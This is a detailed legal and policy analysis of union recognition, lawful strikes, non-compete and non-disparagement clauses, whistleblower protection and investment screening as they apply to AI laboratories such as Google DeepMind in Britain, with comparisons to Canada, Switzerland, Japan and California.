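In February 2025 Alphabet removed from its ethics guidelines a promise not to use AI for weapons. Google had made the promise in 2018, after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage. The union campaign at DeepMind dates from the removal, according to a WIRED report relayed by Bot Mutiny. The two unions involved, Unite and the Communication Workers Union (CWU), have also campaigned across Google's whole British workforce. Unite's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched* traces that wider campaign to the layoffs of 2023 and to complaints about pay and appraisals. The wider campaign included an application against Google UK Limited to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), the public body that rules on union recognition. The committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025) concerns that application,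 which preceded the DeepMind application of 2026.

In spring 2026, around the time Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", CWU members at DeepMind voted to request union recognition. Gizmodo's *DeepMind Workers Vote to Unionize Following Google’s Pentagon AI Deal*, citing The Guardian, dates the vote to April, but the CWU's own statement puts it in May. Only CWU members took part, and 98 per cent backed the request. This is almost certainly a share of the votes cast, since CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) describes members "voting by 98%". The union published neither the turnout nor its membership at DeepMind, so the figure could represent a hundred people or several hundred.

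Only some DeepMind workers had a vote. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) quoted Google as saying there had been "no vote to unionize", which was accurate for the workforce as a whole.

On 5 May the CWU wrote to Debbie Weinstein, the head of Google UK, asking Google to recognise both unions and giving it ten working days to respond. On 19 May Google refused voluntary recognition but offered talks through Acas, the state-funded conciliation service. According to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026), this opened a window of 20 working days, which the two sides could extend. In an email to staff, reported by tportal, DeepMind said the talks might lead within months to a formal vote of all eligible employees.

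The talks produced no agreement. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, complained that managers had handed the matter to human resources staff who treated it as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google says it acted in good faith throughout and listened to employees both for and against the union. On 12 November the unions applied to the CAC, and the organisers emailed all UK staff urging them to vote in the ballot they expected in the coming months.

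On 1 December Steinhorn wrote that the vote would come "soon", but gave no date. The CAC must first accept an application, so applying does not guarantee a ballot. The size of the group, 1,000 or 1,200, is also unsettled.

The organisers have four main demands:

- an end to the use of Google's AI by the Israeli and US militaries;
- the return of the promise on weapons and surveillance;
- an independent body to oversee ethics;
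- an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds.

None of these appears in the formal request for recognition that LBC reported.

### How statutory recognition works

Schedule A1 to the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992 lets a union require an employer with at least 21 workers to bargain with it. The union first asks the employer in writing to recognise it for a particular group of workers, called the bargaining unit. If the employer refuses and any talks fail, the union can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC). The DeepMind unions have reached this stage.

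The Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) can accept an application for recognition only if union members make up at least 10 per cent of the bargaining unit. The Employment Rights Act 2025 allows ministers to reduce that figure to as little as 2 per cent. The CAC will normally reject the application if another union is already recognised for any of the same workers. It also used to require evidence that most of the unit would probably favour recognition, which unions usually supplied as a petition. That requirement ended on 6 April 2026, according to the CAC's *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026), so the unions at DeepMind no longer have to show likely majority support to get a ballot.

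If the employer disputes the proposed bargaining unit, the CAC next decides whether it is appropriate, mainly by considering whether it is compatible with effective management. Google might argue that its London engineers work too closely together for DeepMind's staff to bargain separately. If the unit covered all of Google's more than 7,000 UK employees, the unions would need 700 members rather than 100, and many of the extra voters would be sales staff or engineers with no connection to DeepMind. If the unit changes, the CAC has to check that the application still meets the tests.

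A union whose members form a majority of the unit can win recognition without a ballot, though the CAC may still order one, for example in the interests of good industrial relations. Otherwise an independent person runs a secret ballot of everyone in the unit. The union needs a majority of the votes cast. Before April 2026 it also needed the support of at least 40 per cent of the whole unit, so abstentions counted against it.

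| Test in a unit of 1,000 | Before 6 April 2026 | Since 6 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Union members at application | At least 100 | At least 100, unless ministers lower the threshold |
| Evidence of wider support at application | More than 500 workers likely to be in favour | None |
| Result of the ballot | More votes for than against, and at least 400 for | More votes for than against |

Suppose that 600 of the 1,000 vote, 390 in favour and 210 against. With 65 per cent of the vote, the union would win today, but it would have fallen ten votes short under the old rule. It would also win now if only 200 people voted and the result was 101 to 99, although managers would know that just about a tenth of the staff had supported it. The organisers told Steinhorn they hope more than half of the office will vote. At that turnout in an office of 1,200, the union could win with as few as 301 votes,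 whereas the old rule required 480.

A recent ballot at Rockstar Games, the maker of Grand Theft Auto, shows why a vote of union members should be read with caution. Rockstar's UK staff rejected recognition in November 2026 by 75.3 to 24.7 per cent, on a turnout of 93.2 per cent, according to Inquisitr's *Rockstar Games' U.K. staff vote 75.3% against union recognition* (2026). In a unit of 1,000, those percentages would mean about 702 votes against and 230 for, a defeat under either set of rules. The result is weak evidence of how DeepMind's staff would vote, because Rockstar had dismissed 31 union members a year earlier and was launching its biggest game during the vote. But it does show that a union can have hundreds of supporters in a well-paid technology company and still lose badly.

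If the DeepMind unions win, the two sides will try to agree on a method of bargaining. If they cannot, the CAC can impose a legally enforceable one, with a timetable for meetings and written replies. Google would have to meet the unions and respond to their proposals, but would not have to accept them. If the unions lose, they normally cannot apply again for substantially the same unit for three years.

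### Prospect's access agreements with Google and Meta

A third union, Prospect, is recruiting at Google by a different route. Since 30 October 2026, any independent union has been able to request physical and digital access to a workplace with 21 or more workers, even if it has no members there, according to Mishcon de Reya's *The new trade union right of access* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *Trade union access rights* (2026) calls this the first general right of its kind in Great Britain. Union officials can use it to meet, recruit and represent workers, but CMS's *Trade union access rights* says they cannot use it to organise industrial action.

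The agreement Prospect announced with Google on 2 November lets the union speak to employees in person and online, and hold sessions at work on how to join. Stan reports that Prospect signed a similar agreement with Meta in September, covering about 5,000 UK staff, before the new right took effect. Prospect wants to win recognition at Google eventually, with a say over pay, flexible working and how the company introduces AI. Google presented the agreement as an extension of its work with internal staff groups.

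The CAC can settle disputes over access. Covington's *UK Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026) gives maximum fines of £75,000 for a first breach of an access agreement, £150,000 for a second and £500,000 for a third, any of which Google could easily pay. The speed of the agreements suggests that large companies may follow a procedural rule without much pressure, at least when compliance requires little of them. Here it did, because letting union recruiters into an office is a much smaller concession than bargaining with the union.

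The DeepMind unions' November application could fail if, before the CAC accepted it, Google voluntarily recognised Prospect for a group that included some DeepMind staff, because the law generally protects existing bargaining arrangements. There is no sign of this at present, as Prospect is still recruiting.

### Can the unions bargain over military contracts?

DeepMind says its contracts are outside the scope of bargaining, and it is broadly right about what the law can force on Google. Schedule A1 limits compulsory bargaining to pay, hours and holidays. A bargaining method imposed by the CAC would cover only those subjects, so Google could comply with it while refusing to discuss the Pentagon at any meeting.

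Employers and unions can agree to bargain over more than the law requires, and they often do. At Rockstar, a vote in favour would have brought consultation on layoffs and the introduction of AI, as well as bargaining over pay and leave. The DeepMind unions could seek a similar agreement on ethical refusals, but they would need some way to persuade Google to sign it, which makes the threat of a strike important.

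### When a strike over military work is lawful

Strikers normally break their employment contracts, and a union that calls a strike commits a civil wrong by inducing the breach. The 1992 Act protects the union if it acts "in contemplation or furtherance of a trade dispute". Without that protection, the employer can ask a court to stop the strike before it begins and can sue the union for damages.

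Section 244 of the Act defines a trade dispute as one between workers and their own employer that relates "wholly or mainly" to certain subjects. These include:

- terms and conditions of employment, and physical working conditions;
- hiring, dismissal and the duties of employment;
- the allocation of work between workers;
- discipline, union membership and facilities for union officials;
- procedures for negotiation or consultation on any of these, including recognition.

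A strike to make Google recognise the unions could therefore qualify. The identity of Google's customers is not on the list.

The closest precedent is *BBC v Hearn* (1977). A broadcasting union threatened to stop the BBC from transmitting the FA Cup final to South Africa, in protest at apartheid. The Court of Appeal found no trade dispute and granted an injunction. But Lord Denning suggested there might have been one if the union had first asked for a contract term excusing its members from broadcasts to South Africa and the BBC had refused. On that reasoning, DeepMind's unions could ask for a clause excusing researchers from military work and strike if Google refused.

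The House of Lords later cast doubt on this route. In *Universe Tankships v International Transport Workers' Federation* (1982), a union federation had kept a ship in a Welsh port until its owners met several demands, including a payment to the federation's welfare fund. The owners sued to recover the payment and won by three votes to two, because the demand for it did not concern the crew's terms of employment. Lord Cross said that a union cannot turn an unrelated dispute into one about employment by insisting that the employer write the demand into the workers' contracts. Parliament also narrowed the definition in 1982. A dispute must now relate wholly or mainly to the listed subjects, whereas the law Lord Denning was interpreting required only a connection with one of them.

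Two cases about teachers are more helpful to the organisers. In 1993 the Court of Appeal allowed a union to boycott national curriculum tests because the dispute was mainly about workload, even though the union also objected to the tests on educational grounds. In *P v NASUWT* (2003), teachers refused to teach a pupil they considered disruptive. The House of Lords accepted this as a trade dispute, reading "terms and conditions" broadly enough to include what an employer may instruct its staff to do.

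A DeepMind engineer who objects to an instruction to adapt a model for a weapons system is in a similar position to those teachers, so the right to refuse such work is the demand most likely to support a lawful strike. A demand for an ethics body might also qualify if the body would hear disputes about employees' duties, but probably not if it would supervise company policy. Demands to end the contracts or restore the old promise seem too similar to the dispute over the South African broadcast to support a lawful strike.

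Even a right to refuse military work has legal and practical problems. A court would consider the real purpose of the dispute, and Google's lawyers could point to the CWU's own statements that the workers want to stop American and Israeli military use. Military work is also hard to define at a company that builds general-purpose models. A researcher who makes Gemini better at reasoning improves it for the Pentagon as well as for civilian users. A right to refuse only explicitly military tasks would change little for most staff, but one that covered Gemini would excuse them from much of their job, and Google would be very unlikely to accept it.

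Having a US parent company also makes a lawful strike harder, because the dispute must be with the strikers' own employer and a different company in the US may have signed the Pentagon agreement. If the dispute concerns events abroad, its outcome must also be likely to affect the strikers' own employment in one of the listed ways. British law generally bans sympathy strikes too, so London staff could not lawfully stop work only to support colleagues in California.

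### What a "research strike" would require

In May, DeepMind staff in several countries were considering "research strikes". They would abstain from work that would significantly improve core products such as Gemini, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*, and would presumably continue their other duties. Sofia Liguori, the former DeepMind physicist, has since said staff should have gone on strike this year, according to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*.

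British law would treat a research strike as industrial action even if everyone came to work. To keep its legal protection, a union would need a trade dispute and a ballot of the members it expected to call on to take part, with a separate question on action short of a strike. It would not need the employer to recognise it first. Changes in February 2026 cut the notice a union must give the employer from 14 days to 10 and extended the validity of a successful ballot from six months to 12.

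Journalists at the BBC held one of the first large ballots under the new rules in November. Medianews' *Dziennikarze BBC poparli strajk w sporze o przymusowe zwolnienia* (2026) reports that 79 per cent of those voting in Great Britain and abroad backed a strike and 91 per cent backed milder action, on a 75 per cent turnout. Their dispute, over compulsory redundancies, fits easily within section 244. If DeepMind staff also prefer milder action, a research strike might attract more support than a walkout, but the dispute's purpose would still have to satisfy a court.

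Employees who take part in lawful official action have strong protection from dismissal, which since February 2026 no longer runs out after twelve weeks. Those who hold a research strike without the union's authority generally cannot claim unfair dismissal if the company dismisses them during the strike. An employer may also refuse partial work and, if it makes that clear, pay nothing for the period, even to someone who spends most of the week on other tasks.

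Proving that a research strike is happening might be harder. Researchers often choose their own problems, so a manager may be unable to tell a protest from an unproductive month. Secrecy would reduce the risk of punishment for individuals but weaken the protest, since Google has to know why the work has slowed before it can make a concession.

### Collective rights in Canada, Switzerland and Japan

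In Ontario, which includes Toronto, a union that appears to have 40 per cent of a unit as members can normally get a quick vote, and it wins with a majority of the ballots. The employer must then bargain in good faith over a range of subjects that is not limited to a fixed list, as it is in Britain, but strikes are illegal while a collective agreement is in force. Switzerland has no comparable procedure for forcing recognition. Its constitution protects strikes that concern employment relations and do not break a duty to keep the peace. Staff in workplaces with at least 50 employees can elect representatives, whom the employer must inform and consult on certain matters. UNI Europa's *First Google European Works Council to increase worker representation* describes a further agreement that gives Google's staff in Switzerland and the UK rights to information and consultation, but not a veto.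 Bargaining is easiest to start in Japan, where an employer must negotiate with any genuine union that represents even a few of its workers, without a ballot. Compulsory bargaining there still centres on working conditions, and the courts do not protect purely political strikes. Researchers in Tokyo could therefore get a meeting with their employer much sooner than those in London, but would have similar difficulty forcing it to cancel a military contract.

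### The state's power and the workers' power

Parliament made recognition much easier to win at DeepMind when it removed the 40 per cent rule, but the workers still choose their demands. Ministers cannot instruct the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) to accept this application, and they cannot use the recognition procedure to ask Google to test its models more carefully.

Parliament could add the ethical use of an employee's work to the list of compulsory bargaining subjects, or widen the definition of a trade dispute. Google would then face more pressure over military contracts, but ministers would have to consider the effect on the company's investment in Britain.

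Employee pressure does not always depend on labour law. Google gave up Project Maven after a petition and several resignations, though there was no union it had to bargain with. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that such leverage had never been "very direct", and worked by making controversial projects too troublesome to continue. Current and former employees also told her that layoffs and cost-cutting have weakened it since 2018. British law could restore some of it by protecting people who organise and giving them regular meetings with management, even if those meetings never cover work for the Pentagon.

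## Non-competes, confidentiality and whistleblowing

A researcher who objects to how her employer uses her work can resign or speak out without waiting for union recognition. Her contract may make both difficult by barring her from joining a rival for months and forbidding her to reveal company secrets or even criticise the company. The host state's law largely determines how far courts will enforce these terms.

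### DeepMind's non-competes and notice periods

A non-compete clause bars a departing employee from joining a rival for a set time. Former DeepMind employees described theirs to Business Insider in spring 2025. According to heise online's *Google pays AI employees to do nothing for a year*, two of them said six months was common, including for some people who had worked on Gemini, and senior researchers had year-long agreements. Google called the terms standard market practice. TechRider's *Google plătește unii angajați din domeniul AI să nu facă nimic* (2025), another account of the same report, adds that some staff received pay during this time, in effect a long notice period.

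An employer can also keep someone away from rivals through garden leave, in which she serves her notice at home on full pay. She remains an employee, so she cannot start another job. A non-compete begins only when the employment ends, and British law does not require the employer to pay her while it lasts. It is unclear how DeepMind divides its six or twelve months between the two, which matters because a ban on non-competes might not cover garden leave.

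Nando de Freitas, a Microsoft vice president and former DeepMind director, wrote in March 2025 that DeepMind staff contacted him every week "in despair" about their notice periods and non-competes. He told them not to sign such contracts. As an executive at a competitor that might want to hire these people, he had an interest in seeing the clauses weakened. He also claimed that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs the laboratory, opposed them. Google has not said whether the terms have changed under Kavukcuoglu.

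### When an English court enforces a non-compete

English judges treat a non-compete as void unless the employer shows that it protects a legitimate business interest and goes no further than reasonably necessary. Goodwin Procter's *UK Non-Competes* (2026) lists confidential information and customer relationships as the usual interests, and in some cases the stability of a key workforce. A wish to avoid competition is not enough. Judges assess the clause as of the date the parties signed it, considering the employee's role, the work it forbids, the area it covers and how long it lasts.

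A judge may delete words from an excessive clause if what remains still makes sense, but will not rewrite the clause. In *Tillman v Egon Zehnder* (2019), the Supreme Court struck two words from a six-month non-compete in an executive's contract and upheld the rest.

Google's best argument for its non-competes would be that a departing researcher knows unreleased methods. A confidentiality term forbids her to use them, but Google could hardly tell whether she had done so at a new laboratory, and Goodwin Procter notes that courts sometimes accept a non-compete for this reason. The pace of the field weakens the case for a long non-compete, because if a year away leaves a researcher badly out of date, much of what she knew about Google's plans is probably out of date too. A six-month non-compete for someone who knows the design of the next Gemini model looks much easier to defend than a twelve-month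 one for all senior staff.

Few employees will challenge a restrictive covenant in court, because losing could mean an injunction and a large legal bill. Ward Hadaway's *Restrictive covenants and reform* reports the government's concern that workers obey clauses a court would not enforce.

### The British reform proposals

Ministers have been promising to look at non-competes for ten years. Mondaq's *Government Announces Reform To Non-competes In Employment Contracts* (2026) traces the effort from a call for evidence in 2016 to a 2023 pledge of a three-month limit, which never became law. The current attempt began on 26 November 2025 with a government working paper. It offered five options:

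- a limit on length;
- a limit that varies with the size of the employer;
- a complete ban;
- a ban below a salary threshold;
- a ban below the threshold combined with a limit above it.

The Competition and Markets Authority, the UK's competition regulator, backed the combined option in February 2026, according to Withers' *The Competition And Markets Authority Publishes Response On Reform Of Non-compete Clauses* (2026). In September a group of technology founders and investors asked the government to curb non-competes, long notice periods and garden leave. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, announced on 9 October that he would legislate. Mishcon de Reya's *The Government Renews Its Pledge To Restrict Non-compete Clauses* (2026) reports that he called the plan a "Bosman ruling for the innovation sector", a reference to the 1995 judgment that let footballers change clubs freely when their contracts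 ended. The autumn Budget confirmed the plan, and the government expects to publish details in early 2027, with the existing law applying until then.

The options would affect AI researchers differently. A ban below a salary threshold would do little for them, because they earn too much to be covered. A three-month limit would cut DeepMind's longest clauses from twelve months to three. An earlier version of the size-based option, described in Mondaq's *Non-competes*, allowed three months for employers with more than 250 staff and six months for smaller ones. OpenAI's British subsidiary had well under 250 staff in 2025, so unless the law counted the whole corporate group, OpenAI could have bound its London researchers to non-competes for longer than a British company with 300 staff could.

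Employers could also respond with longer notice periods, as some did after the 2023 pledge. Burnham promised options on "the wider use of restrictive practices". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *PM Announces Plans To Restrict The Use Of Non-competes* (2026) suggests these might include a cap on notice periods. Without a cap, DeepMind could keep a researcher employed but at home for a year.

### Ontario, Switzerland, Japan and California

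Ontario has prohibited most non-competes agreed since 25 October 2021. The ban excludes chief executives and other top officers, and people who sell a business and then work for the buyer. It covers only restrictions that apply after employment ends, so long notice periods probably remain lawful.

Switzerland permits non-competes under Articles 340 to 340c of its Code of Obligations. The clause must be in writing and can normally last no more than three years. The employee must have had access to customers or secrets she could use to cause the employer considerable harm. A Swiss judge, unlike an English one, can shorten an excessive clause. The employee can usually free herself by paying the penalty named in the contract, though she may owe further damages. A court will order her to stop working for a rival only if the contract provides for that in writing and the harm is serious enough.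 A well-funded rival could therefore pay the penalty and hire her at once.

Japan has no statute on non-compete clauses. Judges ask whether a clause is so unreasonable that it offends public policy, and consider the employer's interest, the employee's position, the length and scope of the restriction and any payment for it. In the *Foseco Japan* case of 1970, a court upheld a two-year ban on two researchers who knew technical secrets. Courts have since become more sceptical of clauses that long.

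California law voids almost all employee non-competes. Since January 2024 it has also treated them as unenforceable regardless of where and when the parties signed them, which matters for a London researcher who takes a job in San Francisco.

Suppose a senior researcher resigns on 31 December 2026 to join a rival in the same city. In London, Toronto and Zurich, her contract requires three months' notice, followed by a six-month non-compete. In San Francisco, she has no notice period, as is usual there.

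| City | Employment ends | Earliest start if the non-compete is valid | Earliest start if it is void |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | 31 March 2027 | 1 October 2027 | 1 April 2027 |
| Toronto | 31 March 2027 | Does not apply | 1 April 2027 |
| Zurich | 31 March 2027 | 1 October 2027, or sooner if a judge shortens it or she pays to leave | 1 April 2027 |
| San Francisco | 31 December 2026 | Does not apply | 1 January 2027 |

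With a one-year clause, the London date would become 1 April 2028. Many British contracts subtract time spent on garden leave from the non-compete, which would bring the six-month case forward to 1 July 2027. In every city she would still have to keep her former employer's trade secrets confidential.

### Who gains from a ban

A British ban on non-competes would help London start-ups by letting them hire from DeepMind without a long wait. It would also help the London offices of OpenAI and Anthropic, which can pay far more, so it might do more to spread staff among American companies than to build British ones. Start-ups can also lose from a ban, because a richer competitor could hire their key people immediately.

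Industries are divided over the reforms. TheCityUK represents financial services, and its *Our response to the Department for Business and Trade (DBT) working paper* (2026) says the reforms could damage the competition and innovation they are meant to promote. Most employer clients surveyed by Mishcon de Reya preferred no change, and the least unpopular reform was a cap, ideally at six or twelve months. Supporters of reform cite Silicon Valley's growth under California's ban, but the ban's contribution is hard to isolate because the region also had strong universities and plenty of investors.

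Under present law, a non-compete clause makes it harder for a researcher to join a rival in Britain than one in California, at least if she can get an American visa. If a DeepMind researcher joins a rival in London, Google can easily sue her there. If she moves to San Francisco, Google can still seek an order in London, but a Californian court is unlikely to enforce it. The clause also does nothing to stop Google from transferring its own staff to California. If ministers want researchers to stay in Britain, these effects are a better argument for reform than the comparison with Silicon Valley.

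### DeepMind's lifelong ban on criticism

A non-disparagement clause goes further than confidentiality terms, which protect secrets, because it forbids criticism even when the critic uses only public facts. DeepMind's clause came to public attention on 21 October 2026, the day after Sofia Liguori left the company. She told the BBC that she had resigned over Google's growing military work and that "in principle" she could not criticise Google for the rest of her life. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had left earlier that month for similar reasons, posted the text of the clause from an agreement he signed in 2024. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports both her statement and his post.

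Kirsch said that the clause made no exception for whistleblowing, and that he had formally complained about it in September without result. After the BBC interview, other British staff found the same clause in their contracts, and dozens discussed it on an internal messaging platform.

Google told the BBC that it reviews public-sector contracts against its AI principles and acceptable use policies. It took longer to answer the complaint about the clause, but on 30 October an executive told staff that Google would not enforce it against people who leave. On 3 November a spokesperson said that contracts for new hires no longer extended the ban beyond their employment. Existing contracts did not change, and staff wanted Google to revise those too, according to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*. Steinhorn reports that Google was considering this by 1 December.

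Liguori told Steinhorn that she had found no other frontier developer with such a restrictive clause. OpenAI had a similar clause until May 2024. Its exit agreements included a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, and departing staff who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice within days of press reports about it. At both companies, publicity quickly brought about a change that no court or regulator had tried to force.

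### What British law protects

Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, employers may not punish workers for making a "protected disclosure", which is a qualifying report of wrongdoing. This protection covers employees, agency staff and many contractors from their first day, and former workers if their old employer retaliates. It does not cover most job applicants or the genuinely self-employed.

The worker must disclose information, since an opinion alone does not qualify. She must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and that the information tends to show one of the following:

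- a crime;
- a breach of a legal obligation;
- a miscarriage of justice;
- a danger to someone's health or safety;
- damage to the environment;
- sexual harassment, since April 2026;
- a deliberate attempt to conceal any of these.

The wrongdoing can take place anywhere, and the law it breaches can be foreign. A London engineer could therefore report that her American parent company had broken California's law on frontier models. This is a rare case in which British law applies directly to a parent company's conduct abroad.

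Many warnings about AI concern things that are lawful and may never happen, and the Act covers these less well. A danger to health or safety counts if it has happened, is happening or is "likely". In *Kraus v Penna* (2003), an appeal tribunal read "likely" as more probable than not. A researcher who believes that a model has a 5 per cent chance of helping someone carry out a mass-casualty attack might have no protection on that ground, however reasonable her estimate. She would be better protected if she could also point to a breach of a legal duty, but Britain imposes few duties on developers.

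Who she tells also matters. Reporting to her employer is easiest, and she can always consult a lawyer. She can also go to a "prescribed person", an outside body on a list kept by ministers, if she reasonably believes that the matter falls within its remit and that her information is substantially true. The list includes the data protection regulator, the competition regulator and the Health and Safety Executive, which handles both workplace accidents and risks to the public from people's work. Members of Parliament can receive reports on any subject the list covers.

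AISI, the government body best able to understand evidence about a dangerous model, does not appear to be on the UK's list of prescribed persons for whistleblowing. It is therefore one of the riskier places for a worker to take such evidence, because she would have to meet roughly the same conditions as if she went to a newspaper. She must not act for personal gain, and the disclosure must be reasonable in the circumstances. Normally she must also have raised the matter already, or have good reason to fear retaliation or the concealment of evidence. The conditions are looser for exceptionally serious wrongdoing.

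Section 43J of the Act makes any term between worker and employer void in so far as it would prevent a protected disclosure. Without that rule, an employer could avoid the Act by requiring silence from everyone it hired. The rest of the term remains in force. A lifelong ban on criticism cannot stop a DeepMind researcher from reporting a crime to the right body, but it might still apply to her general criticism of the company's direction.

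Much of what Liguori said publicly was of the second kind. In her farewell letter, quoted at length in Virgilio's *Italiana Sofia Liguori lascia Google Deepmind per l'uso dell'AI in campo militare*, she says she is disillusioned and believes DeepMind's technology will no longer do more good than harm. The military contracts she criticised were already public. She also complained of too little human oversight in automated killing, which could support a protected disclosure if she had given specific facts that tended to show a breach of the laws of war. Section 43J probably does not cover most of her remarks. In practice, Google's promise not to enforce the clause protects her more, as does a British court's likely reluctance to silence someone for life. Staff without her confidence or a lawyer may keep quiet. One employee said that if the clause was unenforceable, its purpose was "to basically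 intimidate people".

### The dismissal claim

The DeepMind engineer who says Google dismissed him for protesting is testing these rules in an employment tribunal. He used internal forums, emails and flyers to criticise Google's supply of technology to the Israeli military, and supported a petition to restore the company's promise not to build AI for weapons. He says HR managers discouraged him from raising either subject, and that Google dismissed him after he handed out more flyers.

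Foxglove, a campaign group supporting the engineer, dates his dismissal to October 2025 in *Google facing court for retaliation against Gaza whistleblower* (2026). Computer Weekly's *Google AI engineer claims dismissal for opposing tech sales to Israel* dates it to September. According to NDTV, Google concluded that he had resigned rather than been dismissed. He denies resigning. Google DeepMind told Computer Weekly that his account "does not accurately reflect the facts", and that it would not dismiss anyone for sharing opinions in line with company policies.

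He claims unfair dismissal, discrimination against his belief that no one should be complicit in war crimes, and mistreatment for whistleblowing. The whistleblowing claim rests on Google's alleged failure to meet a duty under international law to prevent genocide. The Genocide Convention places that duty on states, so Google can argue that it had no such duty. That may not defeat the claim, because the Court of Appeal held in *Babula v Waltham Forest College* (2007) that a whistleblower who is wrong about the law can still be protected if the belief is reasonable. The flyers could be a bigger difficulty, because a tribunal may see them as political argument addressed to colleagues, and the easiest route to protection requires disclosing information to the employer.

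The belief claim does not require a disclosure. Equality law protects serious philosophical beliefs. If the tribunal accepts that his is one, Google would have to show that it was responding to objectionable conduct and that its response was proportionate. A win on this ground would help employees who object to military work but have nothing to disclose.

### Whistleblowers in Canada, Switzerland and Japan

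Canada has no general whistleblowing law for private companies. Its Criminal Code makes it an offence to punish an employee for reporting a crime to the authorities, and other statutes protect whistleblowers in specific areas such as workplace safety and securities. A Toronto researcher who warned about a dangerous but lawful model would have little legal protection.

Switzerland protects whistleblowers even less. Parliament rejected a whistleblowing bill for the last time in 2020. Courts expect an employee to go to the employer first, then to the authorities, and to the public only as a last resort. A dismissal stands even if a judge finds it abusive, and compensation cannot exceed six months' pay. Swiss criminal law also punishes people who pass Swiss business secrets to foreign governments, so an engineer in Zurich could risk prosecution by sending evidence to AISI.

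Japan, by contrast, has strengthened its Whistleblower Protection Act through amendments that were passed in June 2025 and took effect on 1 December 2026. Employers who dismiss or discipline someone for a protected report face criminal penalties, with fines of up to ¥30 million for companies. If the punishment comes within a year of the report, the law presumes that the report was the reason. The amendments also extend protection to freelancers and void agreements that obstruct reporting, much as section 43J does in Britain. But the Act covers only breaches of listed laws that carry criminal or administrative penalties. Japan's 2025 law on AI has no penalties, so the Act would not cover a breach of it.

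Whistleblowers in Ireland, where OpenAI has its European headquarters, have a more direct route. EU whistleblowing rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the EU's AI Office runs a channel for reports.

### What a host government could learn

Britain has no general power to demand a developer's internal test results, but an employee may lawfully take them to a regulator if they show wrongdoing. Employees may also know things that no formal request would uncover. Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations* reports that Alex Turner, a safety researcher who left DeepMind in June 2026, later wrote that senior managers had insisted Google would not sign a classified Pentagon deal, which it then signed. An inspector who asked for the contract would not learn about those assurances.

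A government receives such information by chance, because it cannot order a researcher to come forward. She may also see only a small part of a project run from California. Anonymity is hard to preserve in small offices. At Anthropic's Zurich site, managers could probably guess who had reported a problem with a particular training run. DeepMind's larger London workforce offers more anonymity.

A whistleblower's report is most useful to a body that can follow it up. The Health and Safety Executive and the data protection regulator can require documents and inspect premises, but neither specialises in frontier models. AISI has that expertise but cannot require documents or inspect premises. Ministers could add AISI to the list of prescribed bodies by order, without a new Act of Parliament, and a researcher who took her evidence there would then qualify for whistleblower protection much more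 easily.

The main objection is that AISI depends on developers' goodwill for early access to their models, and developers may share less with an institute that also collects complaints about them. Ministers could reduce that risk by naming a separate body to receive reports and letting it ask AISI's staff for technical advice. Either arrangement would give Britain a source of information that a parent company could not easily cut off, but only while people with something to report still worked in London.

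## Investment screening, export control and security powers

British ministers cannot use employment law to stop an AI developer from selling a laboratory or sending its work abroad, but the National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets them review, block or impose conditions on acquisitions on security grounds. This power is usually called investment screening. The Act's definitions are broad enough to include a trained AI model, but the Act gives ministers no general control over companies that foreigners already own.

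### What triggers a review in the UK

A review needs a "trigger event", which happens when someone gains control of an organisation or an asset. For a company, the usual test is whether a buyer's share of the stock or votes rises above 25 per cent, above 50 per cent, or to at least 75 per cent. A smaller stake counts if it lets the buyer materially influence the company's policy.

UK ministers can review the purchase of a foreign company if it carries on activities in the UK or supplies goods or services to people there. They could review the purchase if a buyer took a controlling stake in Anthropic, for example, because Anthropic has an office in London. Ashurst's *UK national security and investment control regime* points out that British buyers are not exempt.

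Assets include land, equipment, and "ideas, information or techniques" that have economic value. The Act's examples include trade secrets, source code, algorithms and software but not model weights, which easily fit the description. Information qualifies only if someone uses it in connection with activities in the UK or with supplying goods or services to people there. Any model with London developers or British customers would meet this test.

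Buyers must notify the UK government before taking over a company in any of 17 sensitive areas, including AI. Completing the deal without approval is an offence and makes it void. The current AI category covers companies that research or develop AI for identifying or tracking things and people, for advanced robotics, or for cyber security. Any large developer probably does some of this. In March 2026 ministers announced a narrower definition, limited to organisations that create or modify AI systems, in the UK Government's *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026). This would exclude companies that only use AI, but OpenAI and DeepMind would still be covered.

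The parties to an asset deal do not have to notify the government, although ministers can still call the deal in for review. Imperial College London's guide to the rules, *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, explains that the parties may notify voluntarily if they want certainty.

### How far back the Act reaches and what ministers can order

Ministers can call in a deal up to five years after it completes, but only within six months of learning about it. The five-year limit does not apply if the buyer was required to notify the deal and did not. The power covers deals that took place on or after 12 November 2020, more than a year before the Act came fully into force.

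LetterOne, an investment company whose founders include Russian billionaires under sanctions, bought the British broadband company Upp in January 2021. Ministers ordered it to sell Upp in December 2022, and the High Court rejected its challenge in 2024.

Google bought DeepMind almost seven years too early for the Act to cover the purchase. The 2023 merger with Google Brain falls inside the five-year period, but Google announced it publicly, so ministers' six months to act on anything they learned at the time have almost certainly run out. If there was also a private transfer of rights that ministers never heard about, they might still have time to review it.

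The first stage of a review lasts 30 working days. Ministers can add another 45, and more if the buyer agrees. They can make an interim order to keep things as they are during the review. They can make a final order only if they conclude that the deal more likely than not creates a risk to national security, and that the order is necessary and proportionate. In a final order, they can require people to do or stop doing particular things, and can appoint someone to run or supervise the activities concerned.

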